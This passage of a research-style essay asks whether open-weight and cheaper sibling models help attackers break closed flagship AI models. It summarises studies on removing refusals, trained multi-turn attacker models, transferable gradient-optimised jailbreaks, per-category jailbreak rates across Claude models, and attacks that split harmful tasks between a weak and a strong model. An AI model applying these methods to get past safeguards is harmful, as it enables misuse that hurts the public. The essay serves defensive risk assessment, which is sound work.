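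Google described the removal of safeguards as "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that its models undergo rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses what its open models can do and withholds any that pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Assessing what a model can do is a more relevant check than measuring how often it refuses. If anyone can remove a model's refusals in minutes, the refusals will still stop casual misuse, but the developer has to assume that attackers will use the model without them.

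A developer could instead try to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. OpenAI did some of this for gpt-oss, reusing the filters it had built for GPT-4o and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed sibling of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. With refusals trained out of both, the two models did about equally well on biology. This amount of filtering had no substantial effect, though more thorough filtering might work better. Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, also told the Financial Times that a model that has never seen dangerous material may not recognize when someone is using it maliciously.

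### Practice for attacks on closed models

A model too weak to do much damage itself could still be useful for developing attacks on its family's flagship. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker model to jailbreak other models in conversations of up to five turns. It learned by trial and error against one open-weight model, and the researchers then tested it against others. As in the experiments by Nihal and colleagues, a way of steering a conversation transferred between models, rather than a fixed prompt. This kind of training takes a very large number of harmful conversations. A company might notice them on its own servers, but it can't see them on a model the attacker has downloaded.

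The table gives the success rate of a single conversation, averaged over 159 harmful requests. The grader was the same classifier that rewarded the attacker during its training.

| Attacker trained on | Success on that model | Success on related models | Success on unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | Qwen2.5 14B: 70.7%; 32B: 67.3%; 72B: 64.2% | gpt-oss-20b: 43.2%; Llama 3.1 8B: 45.3% |
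| gpt-oss-20b | 84.1% | gpt-oss-120b: 75.5%; GPT-4.1 mini: 76.1%; GPT-4o: 71.1% | Qwen2.5 7B: 85.3%; Llama 3.1 8B: 56.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | Gemma 3 4B: 80.5%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 68.8%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 70.2% | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1% | not given | Qwen2.5 7B: 89.3%; gpt-oss-20b: 49.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B | 83.6% and 84.5% | GPT-4.1 mini: 79.0%; GPT-4o: 74.8% | Qwen2.5 7B: 90.6%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 79.7%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 77.8% |

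He and colleagues conclude that an attacker often transfers better within a family, and the Qwen results seem to support this. The attacker trained on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 64% of the time on the 72B version, which is ten times larger, but only 43% to 45% of the time on two unrelated models. Those two models may simply be harder to attack, though. Attackers trained only on gpt-oss-20b or only on Llama 3.1 8B did about as well on Qwen2.5 7B as the attacker trained on it. If the larger Qwen models are also easy to attack, that alone could explain the Qwen attacker's success against them. Testing the unrelated attackers on the larger Qwen models would have helped separate the two explanations.

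The gpt-oss results have a similar problem. The attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b was quite successful against OpenAI's closed models, but it was more successful against the unrelated Qwen2.5 7B than against gpt-oss-20b's larger sibling, gpt-oss-120b. No attacker trained entirely on other companies' models was tested against GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4o, so we have no baseline for judging how much training on gpt-oss helped.

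The Gemini results include something closer to a baseline, and it counts against the family effect. The attacker in the last row had never trained on Gemma, but it beat the Gemma-trained attacker by about 11 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the attacker in the last row had trained on two models and the other on one. An attacker trained on Gemma and another model might have done better than both. Still, someone could have attacked Gemini very effectively without Gemma.

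How the attacker was trained mattered more than whether it was trained against a related model. When the researchers changed one part of the reward, the Gemma-trained attacker's success rate on Gemma itself rose from 77% to 84%, while its success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% to 31%. That 39-point drop is larger than any gap in the table between an attacker's results on related and unrelated models. An attacker can apparently become too specialized in the model it was trained against, even when the target is a related model.

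In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the gradients of an open model, Qwen2.5 14B, to optimize attacks, then converted the results into ordinary text and sent that text to other models. The success rate, averaged over two search methods, was 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It ranged from 41.2% to 60.6% on the open-weight models in the same comparison.

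Wu and colleagues point out that filters around the hosted models, the size of the models and differences in their safety training could all contribute to the low figure on Claude, and that their experiments don't separate these causes. The lack of an open Claude for attackers to practice on can't explain the figure, because the attacks on GPT-4.1 and Gemini came from the same Qwen model.

The open-weight targets provide a rough test of whether the attacks work better within the source model's family. They worked 41.9% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B, a sibling of the source model, and 44.4% of the time on the unrelated Mistral 7B. Some models were easier to break from the start, so a fairer measure is how much optimizing the prompts raised the success rate. The increase was 23 points on Qwen2.5 7B and 25 on the newer Qwen3.5 9B, compared with 20 (Llama 3.1 8B), 20 (Mistral 7B), 23 (Yi 6B) and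 28 (Gemma 3 9B) on four unrelated models. There is no sign of a large family effect, though six models are too few to rule out a small one.

Another result from Wu and colleagues complicates the earlier finding by Angell and colleagues that strong jailbreaks transfer best. One of their two searches looked for attacks that worked reliably on Qwen2.5 14B, and the other looked for attacks in places where small changes could flip the model between refusing and complying. The first search's attacks worked better on Qwen itself, but the second's transferred better to every target. Angell and colleagues compared individual prompts, while Wu and colleagues compared whole collections, so both results could be right. Still, an attacker who keeps whatever works best on the surrogate may miss attacks that transfer better.

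The attackers trained by He and colleagues succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro about twice as often as the fixed prompts from Wu and colleagues. The two studies used different requests and graders, but a difference in this direction would be expected, because an attacker that can respond to the target depends less on how closely the practice model matches it. Neither study tested a closed model with safeguards known to be as extensive as those around GPT-5.6 Sol. The studies give good evidence that practicing on open models helps against closed ones, but little evidence that the practice model has to come from the same family as the target.

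### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark

Meta's recent releases are more closely related to each other than gpt-oss is to OpenAI's closed models. In August 2026, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, its much larger and then closed model. According to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model*, most of this training used logit distillation, in which the student learns the scores the teacher gives to possible next tokens, not just its final text. When compressed, Glimmer takes up less than 20 gigabytes and runs on a single consumer graphics card.

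Distillation of this kind might make Glimmer an unusually good surrogate for Spark. The experiments by Angell and colleagues don't settle this, because distillation made models from different families more alike but had little effect on siblings. Meta's model card for Glimmer, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, describes no test of whether attacks developed on Glimmer also work on Spark.

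The card focuses on what people could do with Glimmer itself. Meta does not count Glimmer as "frontier AI" under its safety framework, because it is generally less capable than Spark, but assessed it anyway. It rated the model's risk as "moderate or lower" in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Only the first rating came from testing Glimmer. Meta inferred the other two from the ratings of Muse Spark 1.0, reasoning that Glimmer is broadly weaker. These two are inherited assessments, safety conclusions that a developer reaches by testing one model and applies to a sibling without repeating the full tests.

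The inference is reasonable for raw ability, since a model that is worse at most things is probably not much better at hacking. But Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* supported a decision to deploy a model that Meta kept under its own control. Users can retrain Glimmer, and the card mentions no test of a version deliberately trained to be dangerous. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss a year earlier.

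In chemistry and biology, Meta compared Glimmer with two open models of similar size, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, and with the larger Kimi K3. Kimi scored higher than Glimmer on all six benchmarks, and Gemma did on four. Meta concluded that releasing Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. That seems fair on the whole, but a few results support it less well. On questions about laboratory protocols, Glimmer scored 80.2%, ahead of Gemma's 75.8% and Qwen's 69.1% and close to Kimi's 81.9%. Also, someone with an ordinary gaming computer may not be able to run Kimi K3, so for that person the two models of similar size are the better baseline.

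The card also reports that in a test of attacks on AI agents, 28.4% succeeded against Glimmer, compared with 25.6% against Gemma and 40.3% against Qwen. Meta recommends that builders put additional guardrails around the model.

Glimmer was the open sibling of a closed flagship for only about two months. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an open version of Spark with 816 billion parameters. An attacker who wants to practice for attacking the hosted Spark can now use this version instead of Glimmer. If the open and hosted versions come from the same pretrained model, they could be extremely similar targets, like the small test models from a single pretraining run.

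Meta gave the open version extra safety training because people would be able to download it. That may help against ordinary misuse, but the gpt-oss experiments give little reason to think the training will survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. The open version could also become a surrogate for Meta's next flagship. In August, Meta was planning a more powerful model, known internally as Watermelon, and The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether it would be open or closed.

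### Weighing the case for release

Much of the research described so far needed gradients or internal activity that outsiders can't normally get from a closed model, which is a good argument for open models. Meta argues that open releases help safety research advance. Open releases also let defenders build tools the original developer hasn't offered, such as the draft-model safeguard by Cai and colleagues.

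Users gain some independence too. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends running the model locally for privacy and lower costs. A hospital or law firm could keep confidential documents on its own computers, and no provider could withdraw the model or raise its price. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that American developers face restrictions on training data that foreign ones don't, and that the United States should ease them if it wants its open models to lead. SiliconANGLE reports that he also wants fewer regulatory obstacles to open models, and that Meta's board is adopting a structure that will let it set safety criteria for releases. Meta and Hugging Face both have an interest in open models, so their enthusiasm isn't independent evidence, but the benefits to researchers and users are real.

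Developers usually answer concerns about misuse by arguing that a release adds little to what attackers can already do. OpenAI pointed out that comparable open models already existed, and Meta made much the same argument for Glimmer. On the available evidence, this argument is fairly strong for direct harm. An attacker who couldn't get gpt-oss in August 2025 could have used DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 with only a modest loss of ability in biology. The argument is also reasonably strong for surrogates, since unrelated open models seem to be about as useful for practice.

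But if Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are close enough to Glimmer that an attacker gains little from it, a researcher or a hospital may not gain much either. To claim a large benefit, a developer has to identify something the new model does that existing ones don't, and then ask whether this also helps attackers. Glimmer's ability to run on cheap hardware helps both researchers and attackers. Any close resemblance to a flagship would also help both, because they could use the smaller model to study the flagship's weaknesses. A developer could get some of the benefit by sharing such a model with selected outside researchers instead of publishing it, but this wouldn't help users who want independence from the developer.

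A company can repair a hosted model after someone finds a weakness, as OpenAI did with Sol. It can publish a better version of an open model, but it can't make anyone stop using the old one. Wallace and colleagues say the lack of meaningful interventions after release is a reason to give extra weight to how a model compares with what is already available. They caution that developers should also look at absolute risk, because small increases can add up.

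A published model becomes less important as better open models appear, and the Financial Times reports that open models have historically come close to the leading closed ones within six to twelve months. But people can also make a published model more capable after release by adding better tools and training it on new data. A worst-case test like OpenAI's therefore estimates what an attacker could do with the methods available at the time, and a developer would have to repeat it to know whether the estimate still holds. If the new result were worse than expected, the developer could warn people and hold back its next model, but the old one would remain available.

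## Several siblings on offer at once: Claude Fable 5 beside Opus 4.8

A developer that releases a new flagship model often keeps selling its older, cheaper ones. An attacker who will accept harmful help from any of them then has more targets. How much the extra targets help the attacker depends on whether the models fail on the same requests.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's models: Opus 4.8, the newer Fable 5, and its successor Fable 5.1. The results show how differently one developer's models can fail under much the same attacks. They can't show how a small sibling affects a family's safety, because none of the three is small.

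### Three Claude models under attack

Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, which range from malware and child abuse to copyright infringement and bad medical advice. An open-weight model that doesn't refuse requests rewrote each one to get it past the target. Only two of the four kinds of attack, tree search and persuasion, ran in full against all three models. In tree search, the attacking model tries several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and revises the rest based on the target's replies. In persuasion, it rewrites the request once, without seeing any replies. A fast scorer flagged apparent successes, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful.

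All three models ran behind the same hosted gateway. Franco did not reproduce the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that surround a finished product, so the results should mostly reflect the models' own training, though some filter may still have been running. Fable 5 gave an empty reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Franco treats an empty reply as the model declining to engage, but a separate classifier that blocked the answer could produce the same result.

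The table gives the attack success rate for tree search and persuasion together, worked out from the counts in the paper.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social harm | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Physical safety | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
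| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Sexual, violent or offensive content | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Advice and manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| All requests | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

No model is the most robust in every category. Fable 5 did best in eight, Opus 4.8 in information and politics, and Fable 5.1 in child safety. In Franco's text, the number for Fable 5 is nine, but by the paper's own counts Fable 5 had 41 jailbreaks on information and politics and Opus 4.8 had 37. That difference is small enough to be chance, and so is the one in child safety, where the counts are 77 and 75.

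Results on narrower subjects are better evidence that the models have different weak spots. Opus 4.8 was jailbroken in 26.7% of attempts involving phishing and ransomware and 21.9% of those involving exploit development, while both Fable models were at or near zero on these subjects. Fable 5.1 was jailbroken in 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. These are the most extreme results among 55 subcategories, some with only a few dozen requests, so a repeat of the study would probably find smaller gaps. But the cybersecurity gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, 134 jailbreaks compared with 4, is far too large to be due to chance.

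The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less certain, because Franco tested that model months later with a different attacking model. A stronger attacker could have raised the success rates of attacks on Fable 5.1, but that can't be the whole explanation, since tree search on child safety succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Franco considers the direction of the difference reliable but its size uncertain. The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges must confirm a jailbreak. Opus 4.8 does worst if one or two are enough, while Fable 5 does best under every grading rule.

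Much of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 comes from its empty replies. Among attempts that drew some answer, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5. An attacker gets nothing from an empty reply, so the lower overall rate still reflects a real obstacle. But if a filter produces the empty replies, an attacker who got around it might do nearly as well against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Fable 5 keeps its lead over Opus 4.8 against persuasion, which succeeded in 3.1% of answered attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

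The category counts also limit how much an attacker could gain from having several of these models to choose from. Tree search tried each request once on each model and succeeded on 5.0% of requests with Fable 5 and 8.5% with Opus 4.8. At least one of the two models would have failed on 8.9% of requests if their failures overlapped as much as the counts allow, and on 13.5% if they didn't overlap at all. Adding Fable 5.1, which failed on 8.8%, raises the range to between 11.2% and 22.3%. Even the low end of that range is higher than the rate for any single model, and more than twice the rate for Fable 5, so judging Anthropic's models by Fable 5 alone would understate the risk from the three together by more than half.

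### Counting success against a group

*New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* measures the overlap directly. The researchers take $N$ harmful requests and a group of $M$ models, and build a separate attack on each model for each request. Let $s_{n,m}$ be 1 if request $n$ succeeds against model $m$ and 0 if it fails. The group's success rate is

$$\text{WASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{m}\,s_{n,m}.$$

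A request therefore counts once if any model gives way, however many others do. For independent failures, the earlier formula for two siblings extends to a group with individual success rates $p_1,\dots,p_M$:

$$1-\prod_{m=1}^{M}(1-p_m).$$

In this experiment, researchers used specially altered pictures to attack LLaVA, a family of open-weight models that answer questions about images. The first two columns below use the same attack method and requests, and the third is calculated with the formula for independent failures.

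| Group | Rates of the single models | At least one model fails | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models from different families | 38.7% to 77.7% | 89.1% | 97.6% |
| Four LLaVA models | 16.7% to 75.2% | 87.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B and 13B | 16.7% and 34.3% | 38.9% | 45.3% |

The attacker gained 12.4 percentage points by choosing among four LLaVA models rather than using the weakest one alone, compared with 11.4 points when the four models came from different families. Sharing a family gave no visible protection here, perhaps because the LLaVA models are only loosely related. One is built on Meta's Llama 2 and others on Vicuna.

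The two models of the same version are more closely related, and the second added only 4.6 points, partly because this group has two members instead of four. But if the two had failed independently, the second would have added 11.0 points, so they evidently failed on many of the same requests. This fits the experiments on identically trained models, in which the failures of more closely related models overlapped more.

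A group of models also gives the attacker more attempts. An attack that failed on one model might have worked on that same model at the second try, but WASR counts a success on the next model as a gain from having more models. Franco's limits have the same flaw. The fair comparison for four siblings is therefore four attempts on the weakest one.

A choice of models may help an attacker more when each model is well protected. Without added defenses, the weakest of the four models from different families failed on 77.7% of requests, which left little room for the attacker to do better. Having all four as targets raised the attacker's success by about 15%. With a defense called ASTRA, the weakest model failed on 13.7% of requests and at least one model failed on 29.5%, so having four targets more than doubled the attacker's success. Commercial flagships also have low failure rates, but the LLaVA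 models and their rivals in this test are much weaker systems, and the figures for added defenses come from models unrelated to one another.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer sells three siblings, and a certain attack succeeds on 5% of requests to the large one, 8% to the middle one and 10% to the small one. These numbers are invented. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one sibling fails is

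$$1-(0.95\times0.92\times0.90)=21.3\%.$$

If every request that breaks a stronger model also breaks the small one, 10% of requests break at least one model. If no request breaks more than one model, 23% do. The developer's published success rates would be the same in all three cases.

Suppose the developer halves every failure rate, to 2.5%, 4% and 5%. If failures are independent, at least one model still fails on 11.1% of requests, slightly more than the 10% for the original three models with complete overlap. The amount of overlap can therefore matter as much as a large improvement in every model.

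How much the siblings' failures overlap also determines which improvements help. If they overlap completely, making the large and middle models safer doesn't reduce an attacker's overall chance of success, because the small model still answers the same 10% of requests. If the failures are independent, improving any one sibling helps. To decide which models to improve, a developer needs to know which case applies, and it can find out only by running the same requests on every sibling and keeping the results for each request.

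Overlap between siblings' weak spots is not good in itself, since a developer could produce complete overlap by making the large model fail wherever the small one does. Overlap also helps an attacker who practices on one sibling in order to attack another, because the same attack works on both. When siblings have different weak spots, an attacker who can choose among them has more weak spots to exploit, but an attack developed on one is less likely to work on the others.

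### What a success is worth

The calculation so far counts every success equally, but a small model's answer may be wrong or useless.

A family score can allow for this by giving each success a value. Let $v_{n,m}$ run from 0, for no useful help with request $n$, to 1, for the best help that any member of the family could give. The score is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{m}\,(s_{n,m}\,v_{n,m}).$$

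This measure keeps the most useful answer the attacker obtained for each request. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* multiplies willingness by ability for single models, and this measure extends that idea to a whole family.

In the same invented example, suppose help from the large model is worth 1, from the middle model 0.6 and from the small model 0.2. If failures are independent, the large model contributes $0.05$. The middle model matters only when the large one has refused, so it contributes $0.95\times0.08\times0.6=0.046$. The small model matters only when both others have refused, so it contributes $0.95\times0.92\times0.10\times0.2=0.017$. The total is 11.3%, about half the unweighted figure.

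The weights change what the developer should do about the small model. Withdrawing it would cut the unweighted score from 21.3% to 12.6%, but the weighted score only from 11.3% to 9.6%. On these numbers, the middle model is the more serious problem, even though it fails less often.

The values have to depend on the request. A small model might write a fraudulent message as well as the flagship does, so its value for that request would be close to 1, while its value for designing a new attack on computer networks might be close to 0. Someone has to estimate these values, which is much harder than counting refusals, and a developer could choose estimates that favor its own models. To be useful, the score also has to be compared with the help an attacker could get from other companies' models, because otherwise it won't show how much the family adds to that help.

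The existing studies measure how harmful answers are, but not whether anyone could use them. The wide-net-casting researchers choose the most harmful-looking answer from the group and score its toxicity, which rose from 0.708 for the weakest LLaVA model to 0.832 for all four, but a toxic answer can still be wrong. Franco's judges rated only whether replies were harmful. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a benchmark to assess the outcomes and impact of a jailbreak, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

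The objection is weaker for Opus 4.8 than for a very small model. Opus 4.8 was among the newest publicly available models from the leading companies in late June 2026, so its help presumably remained useful for many purposes after Fable 5 came out. In cybersecurity, where Opus 4.8 failed far more often, an attacker might accept somewhat weaker help for a much better chance of getting it.

### What public tests show about small siblings

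FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, launched a public ranking of safeguards in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so security depends on the weakest leading models the attacker can reach. The same argument applies to models within a family, but the ranking covers flagship models.

The ranking's four main entries are Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. For the technical report behind it, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) also tested three earlier models: Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. They did not test GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, or any Claude Haiku or Gemini Flash model.

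The researchers combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks. They drew 1,000 of the combinations at random and had an experienced tester design the other 500. They tested the attacks with harmful requests, 360 in total, about five kinds of threats: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these fields. All seven models ran on their companies' own services, where the companies' additional defenses could operate.

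Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $58 and $278 per jailbreak, respectively. It found none for Fable 5 or Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. The relevant cost for a model family is that of jailbreaking the cheapest member that can do the attacker's task. The estimate for Sol therefore can't be used to judge how much an attacker would pay to break Luna.

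The ranking's test can also miss differences between siblings. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, although Franco's cybersecurity attacks succeeded over thirty times as often on Opus 4.8. The two studies don't conflict. FAR.AI used fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the target's replies, and Franco's own fixed disguises succeeded on only 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A model could also fail on many individual requests without any one attack reaching 75%. In addition, FAR.AI's automated grader missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked.

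Even so, Timm and colleagues found one case where having two versions to choose from would help an attacker. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, though in the other fields Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. As long as both are available, an attacker interested in biology can use the older one.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader index on December 1. The index covers 56 closed and open-weight models, 26 of which appeared in the main chart at launch. It combines five evaluations of how well models refuse harmful requests and answer similar harmless ones. It focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse, weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking. Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' services and open-weight models without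 separate safety classifiers, to imitate what a motivated attacker would face.

This approach to open-weight models is sensible, but it makes an open model harder to compare with its closed sibling, since a difference might come from the classifiers and not the models. The combined score can also rise because a model answers more harmless requests. That is useful to a customer choosing a model, but the refusal rate matters more to an attacker choosing a target. Artificial Analysis plots refusal rates against general intelligence, which helps show how much an attacker gains from a success. But it scores each model separately, so the scores can't show how many requests would succeed against at least one model in a family.

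Two other public tests include cheaper siblings, and they give little support to the idea that small models are always easier to break. One is the security company F5's monthly *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, where a higher score is better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 93.63 in June 2026, in the top group. GPT-5.4 Nano scored 76.08 in July, just below the much larger GPT-5.5 at 78.47. A month earlier Nano had been ahead, 74.73 to 65.35. Because GPT-5.5's score rose 13 points in a month, July's two-point gap is not a good basis for ranking the two models.

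The other test comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests for breaking AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists GPT-6.1 Terra as the hardest of 24 models to break in the November 2026 contest, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. Terra was the name of OpenAI's middle tier in the GPT-5.6 generation. The easiest model to break was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. Gray Swan also tests models privately for AI developers, but it says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps full control over what it publishes (Gray Swan, 2026).

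These results agree with an earlier finding by Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), he reported that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and he attributed the improvements in safety to engineering effort. A small sibling is likely to be weak if its developer has put less effort into protecting it, which the developer can choose to change.

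Gray Swan also tests siblings from the same generation on the same private sets of attacks. Attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 3.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol. An attacker who tries both models could succeed against at least one of them anywhere from 3.3% of the time, if every attack that works on Astra also works on Sol, to 6.2%, if no attack works on both.

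## Pairing a weakly guarded model with a stronger one

The helper claim concerns an attacker who uses a weakly guarded model and the flagship on the same job. The attacker doesn't have to jailbreak the flagship, so training it to refuse more reliably may do little to prevent the attack.

### Two models on one job

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observe that many harmful tasks combine a difficult part that is harmless in itself with an easy part that is harmful. A well-guarded flagship model will do the first part, and a weak model with poor safeguards can do the second. Each model may look safe when tested alone, the flagship because it refuses harmful requests and the weak one because it can't do much damage.

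In their formal description, the attacker has a set of models $\mathcal{M}$. At each turn, the attacker sends one of them a prompt based on all the earlier answers. The attacker wins if some output $o$ passes a test, $r(o)=1$, such as being a working malicious program. A safety test of a single model covers only the case in which $\mathcal{M}$ contains just that model.

Jones and colleagues tried this on four tasks. A person decided in advance how to divide the work for two of them, while the weak model chose which harmless questions to put to the stronger one for the other two. The table gives success rates for some of the pairs. Each figure for a model alone is the higher of two success rates, one from asking it for the whole task and one from dividing the task and giving it every part.

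| Task | Weak model | Strong model | Weak alone | Strong alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 13B | Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
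| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 0% | 30.0% |

The fourth task was to write tweets that would make particular users think worse of a politician, with GPT-4 simulating the users. Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus together again did better than either model alone, and the pairing helped more when the same tweets had to work on two users at once.

The weak model has to be reasonably capable, as the 4% for Llama 2 13B shows. The strong model's size mattered less. Llama 2 70B succeeded 39.0% of the time on the flawed code when paired with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest and cheapest of the three Claude 3 models. With Opus it succeeded 42.7% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. So a small model from the same family can also serve as the strong model. For this task, stronger safeguards on Opus alone would have achieved little, because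 an attacker could have used Haiku for the harmless part of the work.

Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 graded the results. Jones and colleagues think grading errors can't explain such large jumps, which is plausible for a rise from 3% to 43%. It is harder to say how much real damage the resulting code could have done.

### Questions that strong models refuse

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) make a more serious criticism in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They point out that capable models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the example hacking tasks that Jones and colleagues give, so an attacker wouldn't need to divide them up. Jones and colleagues also didn't compare pairing with established jailbreaks.

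Brown and colleagues therefore built a harder test of 50 multiple-choice biology questions. They kept a question only if a guarded model refused it, weak open models usually got it wrong, and three capable models that did not refuse it gave the same answer. The weak partner in the main experiment was Qwen2.5 7B. On its own, it got 28% to 33% right, not much better than guessing.

Paired with GPT-5, the weakly guarded model answered up to 50.6% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 alone scored 1.3% when asked directly and 18.7% under the best of four jailbreaks, both below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. GPT-5 answered about 48% of the harmless-looking pieces but only 1% of the original questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused far less, and the best jailbreaks scored higher against it than pairing did, 88.7% compared with 82.0%. Pairing therefore seems most useful against the models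 that refuse most reliably.

But the stronger model helps less when the weaker one can do more by itself. Brown and colleagues also tried larger open-weight models. With GPT-5's help, Qwen2.5 72B improved from 68% to 78%, and Qwen3 235B stayed at 73%. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71%, partly because it had refused some questions when working alone. As open models get better, an attacker who uses them has less to gain from a closed flagship model. The Qwen3 result may exaggerate this, since a Qwen3 model was one of the three that had to agree on the correct answers.

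### Training the weak model on harmless answers

In these experiments the attacker needs both models for every new task. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked whether training an open-weight model on a guarded model's harmless answers could produce a lasting improvement, so that the attacker would no longer need the guarded model.

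The researchers used open-weight models without refusals and tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. They measured the share of the performance gap that the training recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{m(F)-m(W)}{m(S)-m(W)}.$$

Here $m$ is a model's score, $W$ is the weak model before training, $F$ is the same model after training, and $S$ is the strong model answering without its safeguards. A share of 0 means training didn't raise the weak model's score, and a share of 1 means it raised the score to the strong model's level.

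With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model, training on its answers recovered 38.8% of the gap for Llama 3.3 70B and 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the weak model's own answers helped little or made performance worse, so the guarded model evidently contributed something that textbooks didn't. But the baselines didn't include answers from a stronger open-weight model, so they don't show that an attacker needs a closed one.

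The strength of the teacher made a large difference. When Claude 4 Opus supplied the answers, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71.1% of the gap to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't mean that it came close to Claude 4 Opus. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that the same open model improved further with each new release from Anthropic and OpenAI that they used as a teacher. A developer that judges an open model safe to publish may therefore have to reconsider when somebody releases a better closed one.

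Safeguards on the strong model helped only partly. Training on openly harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, and training on comparable harmless answers recovered 33.7%, so refusing the harmful requests removed about a third of the benefit. In a separate test, strict classifiers on a version of Claude blocked nearly all the original harmless questions, but other harmless questions got through and led to about the same improvement as before.

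The scores may overstate how useful the trained models were. The AI grader that compared the answers agreed with chemical weapons experts 88% of the time about which of two answers was better. But a single wrong detail can make a chemical procedure useless, and when the researchers deliberately inserted mistakes into good answers, the grader lowered the score for only about half of them.

### A small model as the attacker

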